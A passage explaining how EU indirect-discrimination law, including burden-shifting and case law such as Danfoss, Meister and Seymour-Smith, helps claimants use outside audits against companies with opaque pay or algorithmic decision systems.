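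### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law makes it easier than American law does to use an outside audit against a secretive company. A neutral rule or practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify it. To justify it, the company must show that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. The practice isn't necessary if a fairer method would work as well. In the US, the claimant has to propose that method.

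The burden of proof also shifts to the company earlier. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. This applies to direct discrimination too, whereas in an American disparate treatment case the burden of proving intent normally stays with the claimant throughout.

In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Danish company that paid individual supplements its employees couldn't understand. Men at the company earned 6.85 percent more than women on average. The court held that when a pay system lacks all transparency, a difference in averages across a relatively large number of employees is enough to make the employer prove that the system isn't discriminatory. An auditor with black-box access can often produce evidence of that kind.

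Refusing to answer doesn't always protect a company. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a job in Germany that matched her qualifications and received no interview or explanation. In 2012 the court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's complete refusal to provide information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. The Dutch ruling against Meta used similar reasoning.

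EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met a British rule requiring two years in a job before an employee could claim unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The court doubted that a gap of this size was enough on its own, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. Repeated audits would be well suited to showing persistence. The test in newer directives is "particular disadvantage", which claimants can prove with or without statistics.

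EU law forbids racial discrimination in employment, housing and many services, but it forbids discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation only in employment and training. An age claim like Mobley's could therefore rely on EU law, while a claim that a tenant score disadvantages older people would depend on national law.

Some countries also allow cases brought by organizations or based on testers. In 2008 the EU Court of Justice confirmed that national law may let an equality body sue without an identified victim, after the director of a Belgian company said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. French criminal law has recognized discrimination against testers since 2006, even when they applied only to expose the discrimination. That law covers only intentional discrimination, so an auditor who finds an unexplained gap in an algorithm's results would still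 have to rely on the civil rules.
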